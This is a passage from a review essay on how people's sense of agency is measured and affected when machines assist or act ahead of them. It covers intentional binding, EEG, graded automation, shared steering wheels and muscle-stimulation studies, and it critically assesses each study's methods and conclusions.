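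Three of the four levels ended with the same button press, so the presence or absence of a movement can't explain the differences among them. But they also differed in how much the person had just been doing. *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard model of time perception in which people count internal pulses and miss some when their attention is elsewhere. If so, a busy operator would judge the delay to be shorter than an idle operator would, regardless of how much control either felt.

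Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, varied workload directly by having 180 online participants hold either two or eight letters in memory while they reproduced a delay of 1,250 to 2,250 ms before a tone. One group pressed a key to cause the tone whenever they liked, a second pressed it after a warning from the computer, and in a third the computer triggered the tone. The average errors were −29, +31 and +84 ms respectively. The largest difference between groups was about 0.3 standard deviations, far smaller than the effects in the simulator.

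Workload mattered only in the group that received a warning, where the error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were missing pulses. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that people keep some sense of agency when the machine intervenes only slightly, but that a heavy mental load then reduces it. They also recommend that systems warn users about two seconds before they have to act. The experiment doesn't support this advice, because it varied the time between the key press and the tone, not the time between the warning and the key press. Varying the warning time would be worth testing, because how much warning people need is central to whether a machine outpaces them.

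In Pfister and colleagues' experiment, a leader pressed a key to produce a tone, which was the signal for a second person to press another key. Leaders judged both intervals shorter than followers did, so binding can extend to actions a person prompts in someone else. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. In their first study (35 people analysed), a key press produced a beep, then a spoken direction, then the movement of a square. People underestimated the time before the beep, judged the time before the spoken direction roughly accurately and overestimated the time before the movement.

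Their second study, the ghost game, left out the beep. The average residual error was −42 ms before the computer's voice (binding of about 0.42 standard deviations) and +31 ms before the ghost's movement, though the second figure did not differ reliably from zero. Giving a specific command changed people's judgements of what they had caused but did not reliably change their judgements of either interval.

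However, the residuals from a line fitted to a set of errors average zero, so if one interval falls below the line, the other has to lie above it. Zero is therefore not a neutral point in this comparison, and the safer conclusion is that people compressed the first interval more than the second. Pfister and colleagues made a firmer comparison because two people judged the same interval.

### Does binding measure agency?

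Much of the dispute concerns the baseline. A voluntary key press differs from a tone in more than intention, because the finger moves and the person feels the key and knows roughly when the press is coming. The press also causes what follows, and people may judge any events they take to be cause and effect as closer together in time. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) calls this causal binding and points out that it would not require intention.

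Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested the idea in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand replay their own earlier presses, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong for real and replayed presses, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up, people reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the replay. If binding measured agency, it should also have been stronger for real presses than for replayed ones.

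Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. In three experiments with 26 people each, participants judged the interval shorter after their own presses than after replayed ones, by 1.06, 0.61 and 0.53 standard deviations. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding after all. The difference appeared even when they mixed long and short intervals, as the original study had. They had suspected that mixing hid the difference in that study, because it encourages people to guess near the middle. They suggest instead that the original hand-tracking device was imprecise.

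Two other studies also included a movement in the comparison condition. In Kong, Aberkane and colleagues' *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024), participants pressed a key, had an experimenter push their finger down on it, or observed two outside events. In every condition, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so that this event was about equally predictable in all of them. The effect was a tone in one experiment and a light bulb in the other, with 43 people in each analysis. The table gives average estimates from this study and the replication.

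| Experiment | Own press | Closest comparison | No hand or finger movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals in blocks | 271 ms | 335 ms (replayed hand) | 308 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, intervals mixed | 315 ms | 351 ms (replayed hand) | 346 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, own movements replayed | 378 ms | 410 ms (replayed hand) | 411 ms |
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 ms | 303 ms (finger pushed down) | 336 ms |
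| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 ms | 238 ms (finger pushed down) | 274 ms |

Kong and colleagues found that the data from the light experiment were more than six times as probable if intention made no difference as if it did. The evidence from the tone experiment was inconclusive. Participants' own presses shortened the judged interval compared with outside events in both experiments, and pushed presses also shortened it in the light experiment.

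These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments, people moved their hand when they pressed the button but not when they watched the replay, so movement could explain the whole difference. Kong and colleagues kept the movement, removed the intention and found little or no change. Movement doesn't explain why Suzuki and colleagues found no difference between pressing and watching, but the replication is still only weak evidence that intention matters.

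Gutzeit and colleagues tested binding without pushing participants' fingers. In their first experiment, 40 people saw a symbol change colour after they pressed a key, or saw a symbol appear and change colour without them. The usual binding effect appeared, with a size of 0.83 standard deviations. In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In the comparison condition, the symbol had already been changing colour at random, so the change after the key press seemed like one that would have happened anyway. Binding no longer differed between the conditions, and the data were about seven times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

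The manipulation of agency worked. The ten people with the lowest ratings in the comparison condition felt, on average, 90% responsible when they controlled the colour and 5% responsible when they did not, but their time judgements did not differ reliably.

A defender of binding could answer that ratings capture the judgement of agency while binding captures the feeling, so the two can disagree. The key press did trigger the last colour change, and the motor system might have learned this even though the person denied it. This reply is coherent, but if agreement with ratings counts in favour of binding and disagreement only shows that the feeling differs from the judgement, ratings can never count against binding. Other evidence would have to show whether the feeling of agency was present.

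Recent studies conflict on whether time judgements measure the sense of agency. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) supports the measure, because people who had stared into a mirror until they felt detached from themselves showed a weaker sense of agency in both their reports and their time judgements. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) provides evidence against it, because binding weakened during learning, even though people gain control as they learn and usually report a stronger sense of agency as they perform better.

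In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano and colleagues, 2026), participants switched on a virtual light bulb with active or passive hand movements. In one experiment, the time before the light seemed to shrink more after passive movements than after active ones, at delays of 400 and 600 ms. Mariano and colleagues infer that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but the result could equally mean that binding failed to measure it.

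Binding scores are also hard to interpret for individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* examined two data sets and found that 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had average action or outcome binding in the wrong direction. From the averages and spreads that Coyle and colleagues report for button presses, we would expect a little over half of people to have at least one reversed score, if the scores follow a bell curve and the two kinds of binding are independent. Some reversals are probably noise, and a reversed score can't show that a particular person has lost their sense of agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite a 2022 finding that scores from the clock and from interval estimation do not correlate, so a study's choice of method may matter.

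### What binding can still show

On balance, the evidence is against treating binding as a direct measure of agency. Binding probably reflects how strongly people connect two events, and intention may add a little to this or nothing. It can still be useful for comparing versions of one system if every version has the same final action, effect and delays, and a similar workload. Coyle and colleagues' assistance experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. If they are met, a difference in binding between versions would show that the design changed how people connect their action with its result, and ratings could help show whether they also felt less in control.

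Such comparisons need more people than most studies have had. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a review in which the average effect in interval estimation was about 0.3 standard deviations. A study in which each person experiences both conditions needs roughly 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Binding is poorly suited to detecting whether a machine outpaces its user. A faster machine usually shortens the delay between command and result, and this alone changes the errors people make in estimating that delay. In Gutzeit and colleagues' first experiment, errors differed by 239 ms between delays of 300 and 700 ms, more than three times the 70 ms difference between the agency and baseline conditions. People underestimated the shorter delays less, so a researcher who compared raw errors for a fast and a slow assistant could mistake the effect of a shorter delay for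 a loss of agency. When a machine acts before the person does, there may also be no action by the person to time.

### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, so the person doesn't have to report anything. About a tenth of a second after a sound, the recording shows a negative dip called the N1. *Absence of electroencephalographic evidence of implicit action-effect intentional binding* (Seignette and Christensen, 2020) cites work going back to 1973 which found that the brain responds less strongly to sounds people make themselves than to sounds from outside, as the comparator account predicts.

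Caspar and colleagues repeated their robot-hand experiment with EEG and analysed data from 15 people. When the robot moved the same finger as the participant, the N1 was 0.84 standard deviations smaller after the expected tone than after the unexpected one. When it moved the wrong finger, the two tones produced similar responses. However, the direct test of whether the robot's movement changed the effect of the tone was inconclusive. The time judgements gave clearer support than in the first experiment. When the tone was the expected one, people now judged the delay to be longer if the robot had moved the wrong finger.

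Participants caused every tone in this experiment themselves, so the smaller N1 shows that the brain predicted a particular sound, not that it distinguished self-caused sounds from others. The N1's link to conscious agency is also uncertain. Caspar and colleagues cite a study in which the N1 was smaller for expected tones but unrelated to whether people judged that they had caused the tones. Seignette and Christensen cite another study in which a later response, the P2, correlated with the reported sense of agency.

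Seignette and Christensen looked for brain activity that reflects binding itself. In each of four sessions, 23 people pressed a button 150 times. Each press was followed by a tone that varied in pitch or in delay, and the two versions of the tone were either equally likely or one was four times as likely as the other. Earlier studies had found stronger binding for more predictable effects, so they expected differences in the build-up of brain activity before the press and in the response to the tone. They found no differences, either at the electrodes they had chosen in advance or across the scalp.

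This null result isn't decisive. Participants made no time judgements, so nobody knows whether binding differed between the sessions. One earlier study also varied whether a tone came at all, whereas here one always did. Cai (2024) did find a correlate with brain imaging, in the right angular gyrus and the nearby inferior parietal lobule. But participants were only watching the actions of an avatar they had previously controlled, so this signal too can appear without any action by the person.

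Unlike time judgements, EEG could take measurements throughout a task without interrupting it, but it needs many repetitions of a sharply timed event. Caspar and colleagues recorded 50 trials per condition and kept about 38 after discarding those spoiled by blinks and other disturbances. An assistant that played the same sound after every completed command could provide enough repetitions. A small N1 would then suggest that the user expected the sound, but someone watching a predictable machine work by itself could expect it just as much.

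## Experiments that vary how much the machine helps

More help can weaken or strengthen felt control, depending on the task. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, felt control fell with every increase in automation, but in the dot game that responded late, it rose with help. The two results are hard to compare because the simulator automated whole steps of the task, while the game had one kind of help that was either on or off.

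Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help gradually within one task. Sixty adults, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a white bar that slid unpredictably from side to side. Before drawing the cursor, the computer removed a fixed share of the tracking error. If *a* is the level of automation, this amounts to

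displayed position = (1 − a) × joystick position + a × centre of the bar

When the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels off centre, participants saw it 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. At full automation it stayed centred whatever they did. Negative levels hindered them by enlarging the error, to 166 pixels at −66%.

The researchers did not tell participants about the help, and they tried to hide it. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so nobody saw it start moving before the joystick did. It also vanished if a participant stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The table gives the differences from unaided tracking, in standard deviations of the individual differences.

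| Level of automation | Share of the joystick error displayed | Felt control | Felt performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| −66% | 166% | −0.75 | −1.90 |
| −33% | 133% | no reliable difference | −0.96 |
| 33% | 67% | +0.65 | +1.71 |
| 66% | 34% | no reliable difference | +2.11 |
| 100% | 0% | −0.58 | +1.63 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| 80% | 20% | no reliable difference | +2.05 |
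| 85% | 15% | no reliable difference | +1.81 |
| 90% | 10% | no reliable difference | +2.02 |
| 95% | 5% | −0.54 | +1.77 |
| 100% | 0% | −0.64 | +1.96 |

In Ueda and colleagues' study, people felt more in control with moderate help than with none. Larger amounts of help, up to 90% automation, made no reliable difference compared with no help, and beyond 90% people felt less in control than without help. Ueda and colleagues conclude that help strengthens the sense of agency until automation exceeds 90%, when it begins to decline, but the decline seems to have started before 80%. The curve also combines two groups who had different conditions to compare, since nobody rated both the moderate levels and those from 80% to 95%.

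### Why felt control can rise as the person contributes less

Participants' own steering got worse in the second experiment. In the example recordings, the joystick strayed further from the bar's centre as help increased, perhaps because the display hid errors that participants would otherwise have corrected. Participants still rated their performance far higher with help than without it.

A good result is evidence that a person did something right, but it is hard to tell how much the machine contributed. At 33% automation, when the joystick is off by 100 pixels, the cursor appears only 33 pixels from where the joystick alone would have put it, on a screen 2,560 pixels wide. Participants could not see that original position, so success was the clearer cue. At 95% automation, the same error produces a gap of 95 pixels, and errors also grew as automation increased. Ueda and colleagues suggest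 that the gap eventually affects felt control more than success does, as the cue-integration account would predict. In a later analysis of their data, larger gaps did go with lower felt control, but they did not measure how reliable either cue was.

A simpler possibility is that people lose the feeling of control when they can no longer see that their movements do anything. At 95% automation, moving the joystick by the equivalent of 100 pixels shifts the cursor by five pixels, the cursor's own width. If so, the 90% threshold is specific to this display and task, and designers should not assume it applies elsewhere.

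Researchers can separate performance from contribution by keeping results constant while changing how the machine intervenes. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, nearly did this with a virtual fixture, software that makes a hand-held device push the user's hand towards the right path. Twelve volunteers used a stylus to follow a moving target in three dimensions for a minute in each of eight modes. A "softness" setting controlled how readily the device gave way to the hand. The researchers measured agency with ten items adapted from the Sense of Agency Scale and workload with the NASA-TLX.

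| Assistance | Average tracking error | Sense of agency (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 mm | 2.05 | 44.0 |
| Softness 2 | about 9 mm | 5.39 | 26.8 |
| Softness 8 | about 14 mm | 6.18 | 57.8 |
| None | about 15 mm | 6.37 | 65.0 |

The conventional fixture and the one with softness 2 were equally accurate, but their agency scores differed by more than three points. People felt most in control with no help at all, when their tracking was worst, so the ratings did not follow success as they had with the moderately assisted joystick. This is probably because volunteers could feel the device pushing. With 12 people and one trial per mode, the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

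Agency ratings may miss subtler differences between kinds of help. In *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026), two forms of assistance improved performance about equally, but one left more room for people's natural variation in movement. Agency ratings did not differ between the two, although usability ratings did.

### When the same amount of help has a different effect

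*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* reports the opposite result from the tracking task, using nearly the same mixing rule. Twenty-four people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a can. The computer blended their chosen direction with a straight line to the goal, while the joystick still set the speed. More automation shortened the arm's path but lowered all four agency ratings, and longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (0.52).

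Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Participants knew about the robot's help, and after each pair of trials they had to say which trial had more help. This drew attention to the machine just as they rated their control. They may also have wanted to take a route other than the computer's straight line, whereas everyone in the tracking task was aiming at the same point.

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argue mainly for the importance of a shared aim. They suggest that drivers keep a sense of agency if the car does what they intend, even when it moves differently from how they would have predicted from their own actions. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, tested this on 19 men in a simulator. A car cut in and suddenly slowed,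 and on half the trials the simulator began braking 100 ms later, well before drivers usually reacted (about 700 ms). With this help, drivers held a steadier speed afterwards and rated their driving higher, but how much control they felt over speed hardly changed.

This result is encouraging for automation that helps people do what they already want to do. However, the drivers did not know about the assistance, which lasted at most four seconds, and the experiment had no condition in which the car acted against their wishes. It therefore shows that people can still feel in control when the help matches their intentions, but it does not show that the match is the reason.

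He (2026), in *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, asked 162 students to make a 30-second piece of music. With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations. With high automation, it wrote the whole piece and participants could make one small edit. Novices rated their agency at 4.96 out of 7 on average with low automation and 3.92 with high automation. Among students with at least six years of training, the averages were 5.18 and 3.45. Each student used only one version, so the lower ratings cannot be the result of comparing it with the others. Mental workload was also lower with high automation, so a low workload score does not show that people feel in control.

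### Reliability and risk-taking

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, examined whether automation also changes how much risk people take. In their task, each pump of a balloon on a screen earns a little money, and a burst balloon earns nothing. In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons themselves and let the computer pump others until they stopped it. Among balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps when pumping themselves and stopped the computer after an average of 14.8.

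In the second experiment, with 43 students, the computer did all the pumping and the conditions differed only in how the pumping began. At the highest level of automation, it began automatically. At the next level, students pressed a specified key within two seconds of a prompt. At the third, they pressed a specified key whenever they chose. With no automation, they chose both the key and the time. Students felt more control over the inflation as automation decreased, with ratings rising from 3.77 to 4.10, 4.58 and 5.12 out of 7.

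Risk-taking tracked felt control less closely. The average number of pumps rose from 20.5 to 21.2 and 21.7 over the first three conditions, but the condition with no automation, where felt control was highest, did not differ reliably from any other. The computer pumped ten times a second, so the difference between 20.5 and 21.7 pumps is about 0.12 seconds. People pressing the stop key slightly later could have produced it without any change in their appetite for risk.

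Chen and Zhang used a mediation analysis to test whether felt control explained the effect of automation. This splits the effect into an indirect part, which operates through felt control, and a direct part, which does not. The indirect part is the product of two slopes: how much felt control changes with each step of automation, and how many more pumps accompany each extra point of felt control at the same level of automation. With invented numbers, if each step lowers felt control by 0.5 points and each point accompanies 0.9 more pumps, the indirect effect is −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45 pumps per step. The actual estimate was −0.44. The direct effect did not differ reliably from zero, so Chen and Zhang conclude that felt control completely mediates the effect.

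The analysis cannot establish this, because the researchers assigned the level of automation but only measured felt control. Students rated their control after each balloon, so a balloon that had just paid well may have made them feel more in control. A confident student might also both rate control highly and pump more, with neither causing the other. Chen and Zhang pooled the unburst balloons from all the students, which mixes such differences between students into the result and probably makes it look more certain than it is. The analysis by He, which traces the loss of agency in music-making through lower workload and a weaker sense of ownership, has the same basic limitation.

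Changing how much control people feel they have, while keeping the automation the same, would give stronger evidence. Chen and Zhang cite a 2019 study by Damen that tried this by delaying feedback in the balloon task. People took more risks when feedback was immediate, but delay could also affect their choices for reasons other than their sense of control.

The third experiment varied reliability. A warning appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and the 51 students knew which rate applied. They felt more in control with the most reliable system than with the least reliable one (3.91 against 3.46) and pumped more times (37.4 against 32.5). In the mediation analysis, felt control accounted for only 0.55 extra pumps per step up in reliability, and the direct effect of reliability accounted for 2.14. The extra pumping may not have been riskier, because the warning came about halfway to the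 bursting point. Someone who saw it at the 30th pump could learn that the balloon would probably survive until at least the 54th.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports a seemingly opposite result. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, pressed a key to avoid it, and then heard a sound. On some trials an assistance system imposed the choice, and on some it displayed its confidence in each option. The 34 people in the analysis underestimated the delay before the sound by 159 ms with the least reliable system and by 127 ms with the most reliable. Reliability made a difference only when the system displayed its confidence.

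Vantrepotte and colleagues interpret the shorter estimates as a stronger sense of agency, and suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when they know the system is often wrong. But they did not ask participants how much control they felt. In the same experiment, without the confidence display, binding was stronger when the system imposed the choice (156 ms) than when participants chose freely (121 ms). People are unlikely to have felt more agency over choices they had not made, so binding may have reflected effort or attention instead.

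The different measures are the more likely reason for the conflict, since one team used ratings and the other used judgements of time. Chen and Zhang instead argue that their system missed dangers while the other raised false alarms, but the dot-cloud system actually varied in how often it picked the correct direction. As the system became more reliable, binding fell but acceptability rose, with average usefulness scores increasing from 45 to 67 out of 100, so approval of a system is a poor substitute for asking about control.

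### Sharing a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, looked for signs of felt control in how people steer. Twenty-four drivers wore a virtual reality headset and held a wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way road, and they had to overtake slower traffic without hitting oncoming vehicles. After one manual drive, each driver made four drives in each of two automated modes:

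- **Haptic shared control:** the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel the automation's pull and correct it continuously.
- **Traded control:** the driver took over completely by applying more than 0.2 newton metres (N m) of torque, or turning force. The automation gradually resumed after the driver's torque had stayed below this level for a second.

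Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told drivers that the system might behave unsafely and that they would need to step in.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Two concerned safety and trust. The researchers had made 15 predictions about how ratings of the other five would relate to recorded behaviour.

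| Statement, in paraphrase | Recorded behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, peak torque, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the reverse of the prediction; no other reliable link |
| The vehicle understood my intentions | Steering conflict, number of takeovers | More conflict went with lower ratings; no reliable link for takeovers |
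| I understood the vehicle | Steering conflict, steering reversals | No reliable link |
| We worked towards the same goal | Steering conflict, peak torque, steering reversals, takeovers | No reliable link |
| I felt responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the automation's path | No reliable link |

Only one of the 15 predictions held: more conflict went with feeling less understood (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). One success in 15 tests could easily be luck, but this result remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Drivers' comments also support it, since some said forceful steering against their wishes made them feel misunderstood. The null results are less informative, because a study of 24 people can miss modest relationships.

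It is unclear why slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues consider whether feeling in control made drivers complacent, but shared control sped up reactions and, in an exploratory analysis, raised control ratings. They suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may make drivers more aware of their own steering. If that is right, a system could give drivers a stronger feeling of control by letting them get closer to danger.

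Shared control had other apparent advantages, including lower peak torque and a longer time to collision. It also produced more takeovers, but the researchers counted a takeover in shared control when conflict began, and in traded control when the driver's torque crossed the threshold. They also defined reaction time differently in the two modes, so differences on either measure may partly reflect the definitions. Average steering conflict did not differ reliably between the modes.

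### Steering conflict as an indicator

Steering conflict is useful because sensors can record it throughout a drive without the driver having to answer questions. George and colleagues multiplied the driver's torque by the automation's, counting only torques above 0.2 N m. They reversed the sign of the product when the two torques opposed each other. If the driver applies 2 N m to the left and the automation applies 1 N m to the right, the conflict is 2. If both turn the wheel left, it is zero. They averaged the conflict over each drive.

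Similar measures exist for other machines. Inui and Ryu calculated conflict energy, which accumulates whenever the device's force *F* opposes the velocity *v* of the user's hand:

conflict energy = ∫ max(0, −F · v) dt

A device that pushes back with 2 newtons while the hand moves at 0.1 metres per second for half a second adds 0.1 joules of conflict energy. The conventional fixture averaged 0.053 joules per trial and the one with softness 2 averaged 0.012, in line with their very different agency scores. A gentle device can also have low conflict energy because it barely helps, so Inui and Ryu divided conflict energy by the total force delivered over time as a second measure.

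For the robot arm, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* proposes measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. If the person steers straight ahead and the computer steers left, blending the two commands equally moves the arm at 45 degrees to the person's command. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency ratings, but more automation both increases the angle and lowers the ratings. A better test would check whether the angle predicts ratings at a fixed level of automation.

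None of these measures directly captures how much control a person feels. In George and colleagues' exploratory analysis, more conflict under shared control was associated with higher ratings of sufficient control, perhaps because drivers who fought the wheel and won felt powerful. Some conflict was also necessary, since drivers had to overrule the car to save the motorcyclist. Conflict therefore seems better suited to detecting that a machine is working against someone's intentions than to measuring felt control. It would be more informative if researchers examined it moment by moment and marked the failures separately. They would also need to record the driver's own torque, because a driver who has given up and let go of the wheel produces no conflict.

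## Experiments in which the machine moves the person first

Steering conflict arises when a person and a machine turn the same wheel, but with electrical muscle stimulation, the forearm current used in the clicking task, the machine can finish a movement before the person starts it. Researchers can set the machine's lead in milliseconds, which makes muscle stimulation the most direct way to measure being outpaced in the laboratory.

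### The tapping task

Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked 12 people to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Unaided, they took about 267 ms on average. Each person then made 50 taps while an electric current moved their ring finger at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the current, so that people could not just report whether they had felt a shock. After each tap, they gave a rating from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

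When the current came within 10 ms of the target's appearance, the taps took about 48 ms and the ratings averaged 1.25. When it came about 300 ms after the target, the ratings averaged 6.81, but the taps took 282 ms, so the current had not sped them up. Taps up to 80 ms faster than a person's unaided average had a mean rating of 5.13, while taps 160 ms faster had a mean of 1.89.

Ratings for gains of up to 80 ms averaged 5.13 but varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.16), so the average probably mixes taps that people fully claimed with taps they disowned. One participant said of very early stimulation, "it's too fast, it moves before I do". Another reported not noticing the current on taps rated 7, although it had often acted first. A high rating can therefore mean that the current outpaced someone without their noticing.

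### Reading a tolerable lead from the curve

Kasahara and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to them. If *g* is the machine's lead, meaning the person's average unaided time minus the time of the stimulated tap, felt agency *A* is

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

In the paper, the exponent has the opposite sign, which would make felt agency rise with the lead. The 77.6 is the lead in milliseconds at which felt agency falls to one half, and the 0.017 sets how steeply it falls. For a lead of 40 ms, the exponent is 0.017 × (40 − 77.6) = −0.64, so felt agency is 1/(1 + e^−0.64) = 1/1.53, or about 0.65. The table gives other values.

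| Machine's lead | Felt agency (0–1) | Equivalent rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.79 | 5.7 |
| 40 ms | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 80 ms | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 120 ms | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 160 ms | 0.20 | 2.2 |

A designer can also use the curve to find the longest lead that keeps felt agency at 0.7 or above, which is about 28 ms.

Kasahara and colleagues chose a lead of 80 ms as the best compromise between speed and agency. They assumed an unaided reaction time of 280 ms and a delay of 40 ms between the current and the tap, so the current had to start 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appeared. But they chose 80 ms because it is close to the middle of the curve, and the experiment does not show that people find a half-lost sense of agency acceptable. The claim in the paper's subtitle of faster reactions "without compromising agency" is too strong for a predicted agency rating of about 4 out of 7.

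People also differ in how much agency they feel at the same lead. On the curves for two participants the paper singles out, a lead of 80 ms gives a felt agency of 0.83 for one and 0.61 for the other.

The lead on any single tap is an estimate, because the current replaces the reaction the person would otherwise have had. Someone who averages 267 ms might have tapped at 190 ms on a particular trial. A stimulated tap at 187 ms would then count as an 80 ms lead, although the machine was only 3 ms ahead. This uncertainty probably makes the curve look more gradual than the experience is.

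### Testing the chosen timing

In a second experiment, 12 new people made ten taps in each of four conditions:

- They tapped while the current also moved the finger, starting 160 ms after the target appeared.
- They tapped while the current moved the finger as soon as the target appeared.
- They relaxed and let the current tap for them, again at 160 ms.
- They tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle at 160 ms.

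People felt more agency with the current at 160 ms than with the immediate current (p = 0.01), but less than when they felt only a tingle. They also tapped faster with the 160 ms current than with the tingle alone (p = 0.01), so the current had done more than prompt them to move.

When people relaxed, the average rating was 1.1, although the current and its timing were the same as in the first condition. Kasahara and colleagues conclude that people must intend the movement to feel any sense of agency. But people told to relax knew they were not supposed to tap, so they would probably have given low ratings anyway.

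This group's unaided reactions averaged 229 ms, not the assumed 280 ms. A current at 160 ms should produce a tap at about 200 ms, so the comparison tests a lead of about 29 ms rather than 80 ms. The result is therefore better evidence that people can keep much of their sense of agency with a lead of around 30 ms than with one of 80 ms.

Two later studies also point to shorter leads. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, repeated the task with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor. At a lead of 40 ms, felt agency stayed above one half for 15 of them. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the better sensor, but they also changed the criterion from the middle of a pooled curve to a lead that suits most people. They also showed people their reaction time before asking for the rating, so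 anyone who saw an implausibly fast time could have worked out that the machine was responsible.

Kim and colleagues found a similar average lead of 47 ms in the clicking task, but individual values ranged from −4 to 122 ms. For the person at −4 ms, even a click at their normal speed was slightly too early.

### Training, and wanting to give up

The 2021 study also tested whether people stay faster after the electrodes come off. On separate days, 17 people trained with a current that came with the signal, one that gave a 40 ms lead, and one that came after their usual reaction. Their unaided reactions were then 3.9 ms faster, 8.1 ms faster and 0.9 ms slower, respectively. Only the improvement after training with the 40 ms lead differed reliably from zero (p = 0.001).

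Kasahara, Takada and colleagues take this as evidence that a sense of agency is the key to lasting improvement. However, the 40 ms lead and the immediate current did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show that preserving agency made the difference. The researchers also measured the improvement only shortly after training.

The interviews are more informative about being outpaced. Three participants described losing motivation when the current came with the signal. One said that catching up was impossible and that they "wanted to give up". Another had lost the motivation to move because the machine would always be faster. With the 40 ms lead, some participants instead said that the timing felt good or that they could focus better. Three people's comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that a large lead can make people disengage even in a task that lasts a few minutes.

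### When the person and the machine choose differently

The tapping task allows only one action, so the machine always does what the person wants. *Whose Touch Is This?* (Tajima et al., 2022) added a choice. Fifteen people saw the words "red" and "blue", each printed in the other colour, and had to touch the one that matched an instruction such as "touch red text". Unaided, they took about 516 ms and were right 77% of the time. The current then moved a finger of the left or right hand, towards the correct or incorrect answer, between 100 and 600 ms after the words appeared.

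When the person and the machine gave the same answer, felt agency rose gradually as the current came later, much as in the tapping task. Ratings were also higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones (p = 0.003). When the person and the machine gave different answers, ratings were either high, if the person had touched the screen first, or low, if the machine had. Better timing can therefore preserve some agency when the machine speeds up a choice the person was already making, but it helps little when the machine makes a different choice.

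The preference for correct answers may partly be an artefact of how Tajima and colleagues classified trials. They counted a trial as a disagreement only if touches landed on both sides of the screen. Suppose the current makes the person touch the wrong word, the screen immediately shows that the answer was wrong, and the person abandons the correct touch they were about to make. That trial counts as an agreement on the wrong answer, and the person will naturally deny having made that touch.

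Kim and colleagues tested a more realistic decision in a game where players had to shoot enemies and spare hostages. Nine people played it without stimulation, with immediate stimulation, with the average lead from the earlier group, and with a lead fitted to each player. The table combines the paper's averages for its two subgroups.

| Condition | Response time | Felt agency (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
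| No stimulation | 267 ms | 6.8 |
| Average lead | 205 ms | 4.1 |
| Personal lead | 216 ms | 4.2 |
| Immediate current | 116 ms | 2.5 |

The paper concludes that well-timed stimulation did not compromise agency, but both adjusted leads lowered the ratings by more than 2.5 points, and both drops were statistically reliable. Fitting the lead to each person made no reliable difference overall. The program already had the enemies' identities, and the experiment did not test the hardest case, in which the program chooses the wrong target.

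### Who starts the movement

A current that follows a person's own movement might harm the sense of agency less than one that comes first. Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, had people hold down a switch, release it whenever they liked and press it again as quickly as possible. The release triggered the current after a delay of 0 to 100 ms, so the person always began the action and the machine could only speed up the press that followed.

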